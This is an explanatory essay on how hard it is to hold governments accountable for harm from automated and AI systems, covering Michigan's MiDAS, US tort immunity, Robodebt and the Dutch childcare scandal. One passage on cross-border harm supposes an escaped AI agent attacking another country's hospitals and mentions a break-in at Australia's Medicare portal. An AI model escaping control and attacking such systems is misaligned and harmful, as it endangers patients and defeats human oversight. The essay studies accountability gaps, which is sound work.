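In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in people's records and accuse them of fraud, often without human review. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, who had received benefits the winter before, that he had committed fraud and owed nearly $20,000. It seized his tax refunds the following June. In September 2015 it admitted that he owed nothing and returned the money. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone and concluded that 93% were wrong.

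Bauserman sued for damages that same September on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that he had missed the six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim, which it counted from the accusation. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took his money. The state then argued that it had never agreed to pay damages for violating its own constitution. The court rejected that defence in 2022 by four votes to three. Three months later, Michigan settled for $20 million, seven years after Bauserman sued.

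He won by a single vote, even though the agency had admitted its mistake. MiDAS also followed fixed rules that an expert could read. A claimant accused by a large neural network might not be able to show why it flagged him.

If a federal agency had accused Bauserman, he would probably have lost. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not for breaches of the Constitution. It also doesn't allow punitive damages or claims based on strict liability, and a judge decides the case without a jury.

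The act's most important limit is the discretionary-function exception, which protects policy choices even when officials choose badly. Courts apply a test with two steps:

1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific action and the official didn't take it, the exception doesn't apply.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political aims? If so, the government is immune.

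In 1988 the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine continue their suit, because regulators had allegedly licensed the product without test data that the rules required. By the same logic, an agency would probably be immune from suit over its decision to buy a fraud-detection system, but not over skipping a human review that a regulation requires. Detailed rules about how agencies must use AI would therefore give victims a basis for suing, as well as guiding officials.

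### When the contractor is protected too

A victim who can't sue the government might sue the company that built the system. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned off Virginia because his escape hatch opened outwards and the water held it shut. The government is immune from claims over injuries that arise from military service, so his father sued the manufacturer. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

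In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out a defence for companies that supply military equipment. A company isn't liable for a dangerous design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the company warned the government about dangers known to the company but not to the government.

An AI developer would struggle to meet the first condition with a general-purpose model, since no official specified in detail how it should behave. It would have a better chance with a system built to the Pentagon's design. Suppose the military ordered an autonomous targeting system over the developer's objections, and the system killed a civilian near an American training range. The developer could point to its warnings, and the government could call the design a policy choice. The victim's family might then recover nothing from either.

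European law leaves similar gaps. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. A police force that uses the same system for ordinary crime still has to comply. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect human rights law.

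Human rights courts still have jurisdiction over European security agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the campaigners who brought the case could do so only because Edward Snowden had leaked secret documents in 2013. People can't challenge surveillance they don't know about, and an AI system reading their messages is no easier to detect than a human analyst doing the same.

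### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Two rich democracies have already harmed very large numbers of their own citizens with automated decisions, using technology far simpler than a frontier model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had claimed too much welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The computer would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing, and send a bill. The recipient then had to prove the bill wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

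Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method was probably unlawful, but the government conceded this in court only in November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. A royal commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay everything it had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials and judges enforced this rule for years, ruining families the model had selected.

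| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents |
| Redress | Refunds of A$751 million, and settlements of A$112 million in 2020 and A$475 million in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim, costing several billion euros in total |
| Politicians | The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He denies it | The whole government resigned in January 2021 |
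| Officials | An inquiry found in 2024 that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct. It could penalise only the four who still worked there | Prosecutors declined to bring charges |

Taxpayers, including the victims, paid for all of this. Damages deter a company because its owners lose money, but no minister or official lost any when the state paid. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. Personal consequences matter more to officials than the size of the settlement, but there were few in either country. Most of the Australians found at fault had left the public service before the findings against them.

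### Harm in another country

International law has a rule about harm that crosses a border. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid the United States $428,000. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Later cases turned this into a duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harms that it knows about or should foresee, but it isn't responsible for every harm that starts on its territory.

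By that principle, if an escaped American AI agent attacked a country's hospitals, that country could argue that the United States should have supervised its developers better. But governments disagree about whether the duty covers harm done through computer networks, and nobody has settled what reasonable supervision of a frontier developer looks like. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. After the break-in at its Medicare portal, Australia complained to OpenAI and began writing its own law.

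Only states can bring that claim, so an injured patient would have to rely on their own government, which might prefer not to quarrel with an ally. Suing the foreign government directly rarely works either. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries suffered abroad, even when an official in Washington made the careless decision. Americans who sue foreign governments face a similar barrier. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit against Ethiopia, which he accused of infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing had taken place outside the United States.

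Officials who make decisions about AI have little to fear from foreigners, who can't vote them out. This may be the largest gap in governments' accountability, because most of the people whom American or Chinese decisions about AI could hurt live in neither country.

### What voters can do

In one exit poll from the US elections of 3 November 2026, 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 state or local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and many respondents were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic.

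Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they can summon officials and demand documents, and they have signalled that they will examine chip exports and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be a great many subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. State attorneys general have brought some of the main cases against AI companies, and Democrats also won that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

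The election didn't remove anyone who had acted against Anthropic. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills. Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override a veto.

Elections can still create a forum that wouldn't otherwise exist. Australia got its royal commission on Robodebt because the opposition promised one and then won power in 2022. But voters judge a government on its whole record, and they may forgive a particular failure. Australians had re-elected the government in 2019 while Robodebt was still running. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister who resigned over the childcare scandal, won the election two months later.

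China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. Citizens have been able to sue government agencies since 1990, though not the party committees that direct them. But officials are sometimes punished quickly. In June 2022 the authorities in Zhengzhou used a Covid-19 health app to restrict the movements of 1,317 people, many of whom wanted to protest about savings frozen in local banks. The story spread online, and within about two weeks the city's disciplinary body had penalised five officials, a much faster response than any to Robodebt.

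But the disciplinary body answered to the party and could have ignored the depositors if its superiors had preferred. Similarly, a Chinese developer that objected to its government's surveillance plans could raise the matter privately, but it couldn't expect a judge to rule publicly that the defence minister had broken the law.
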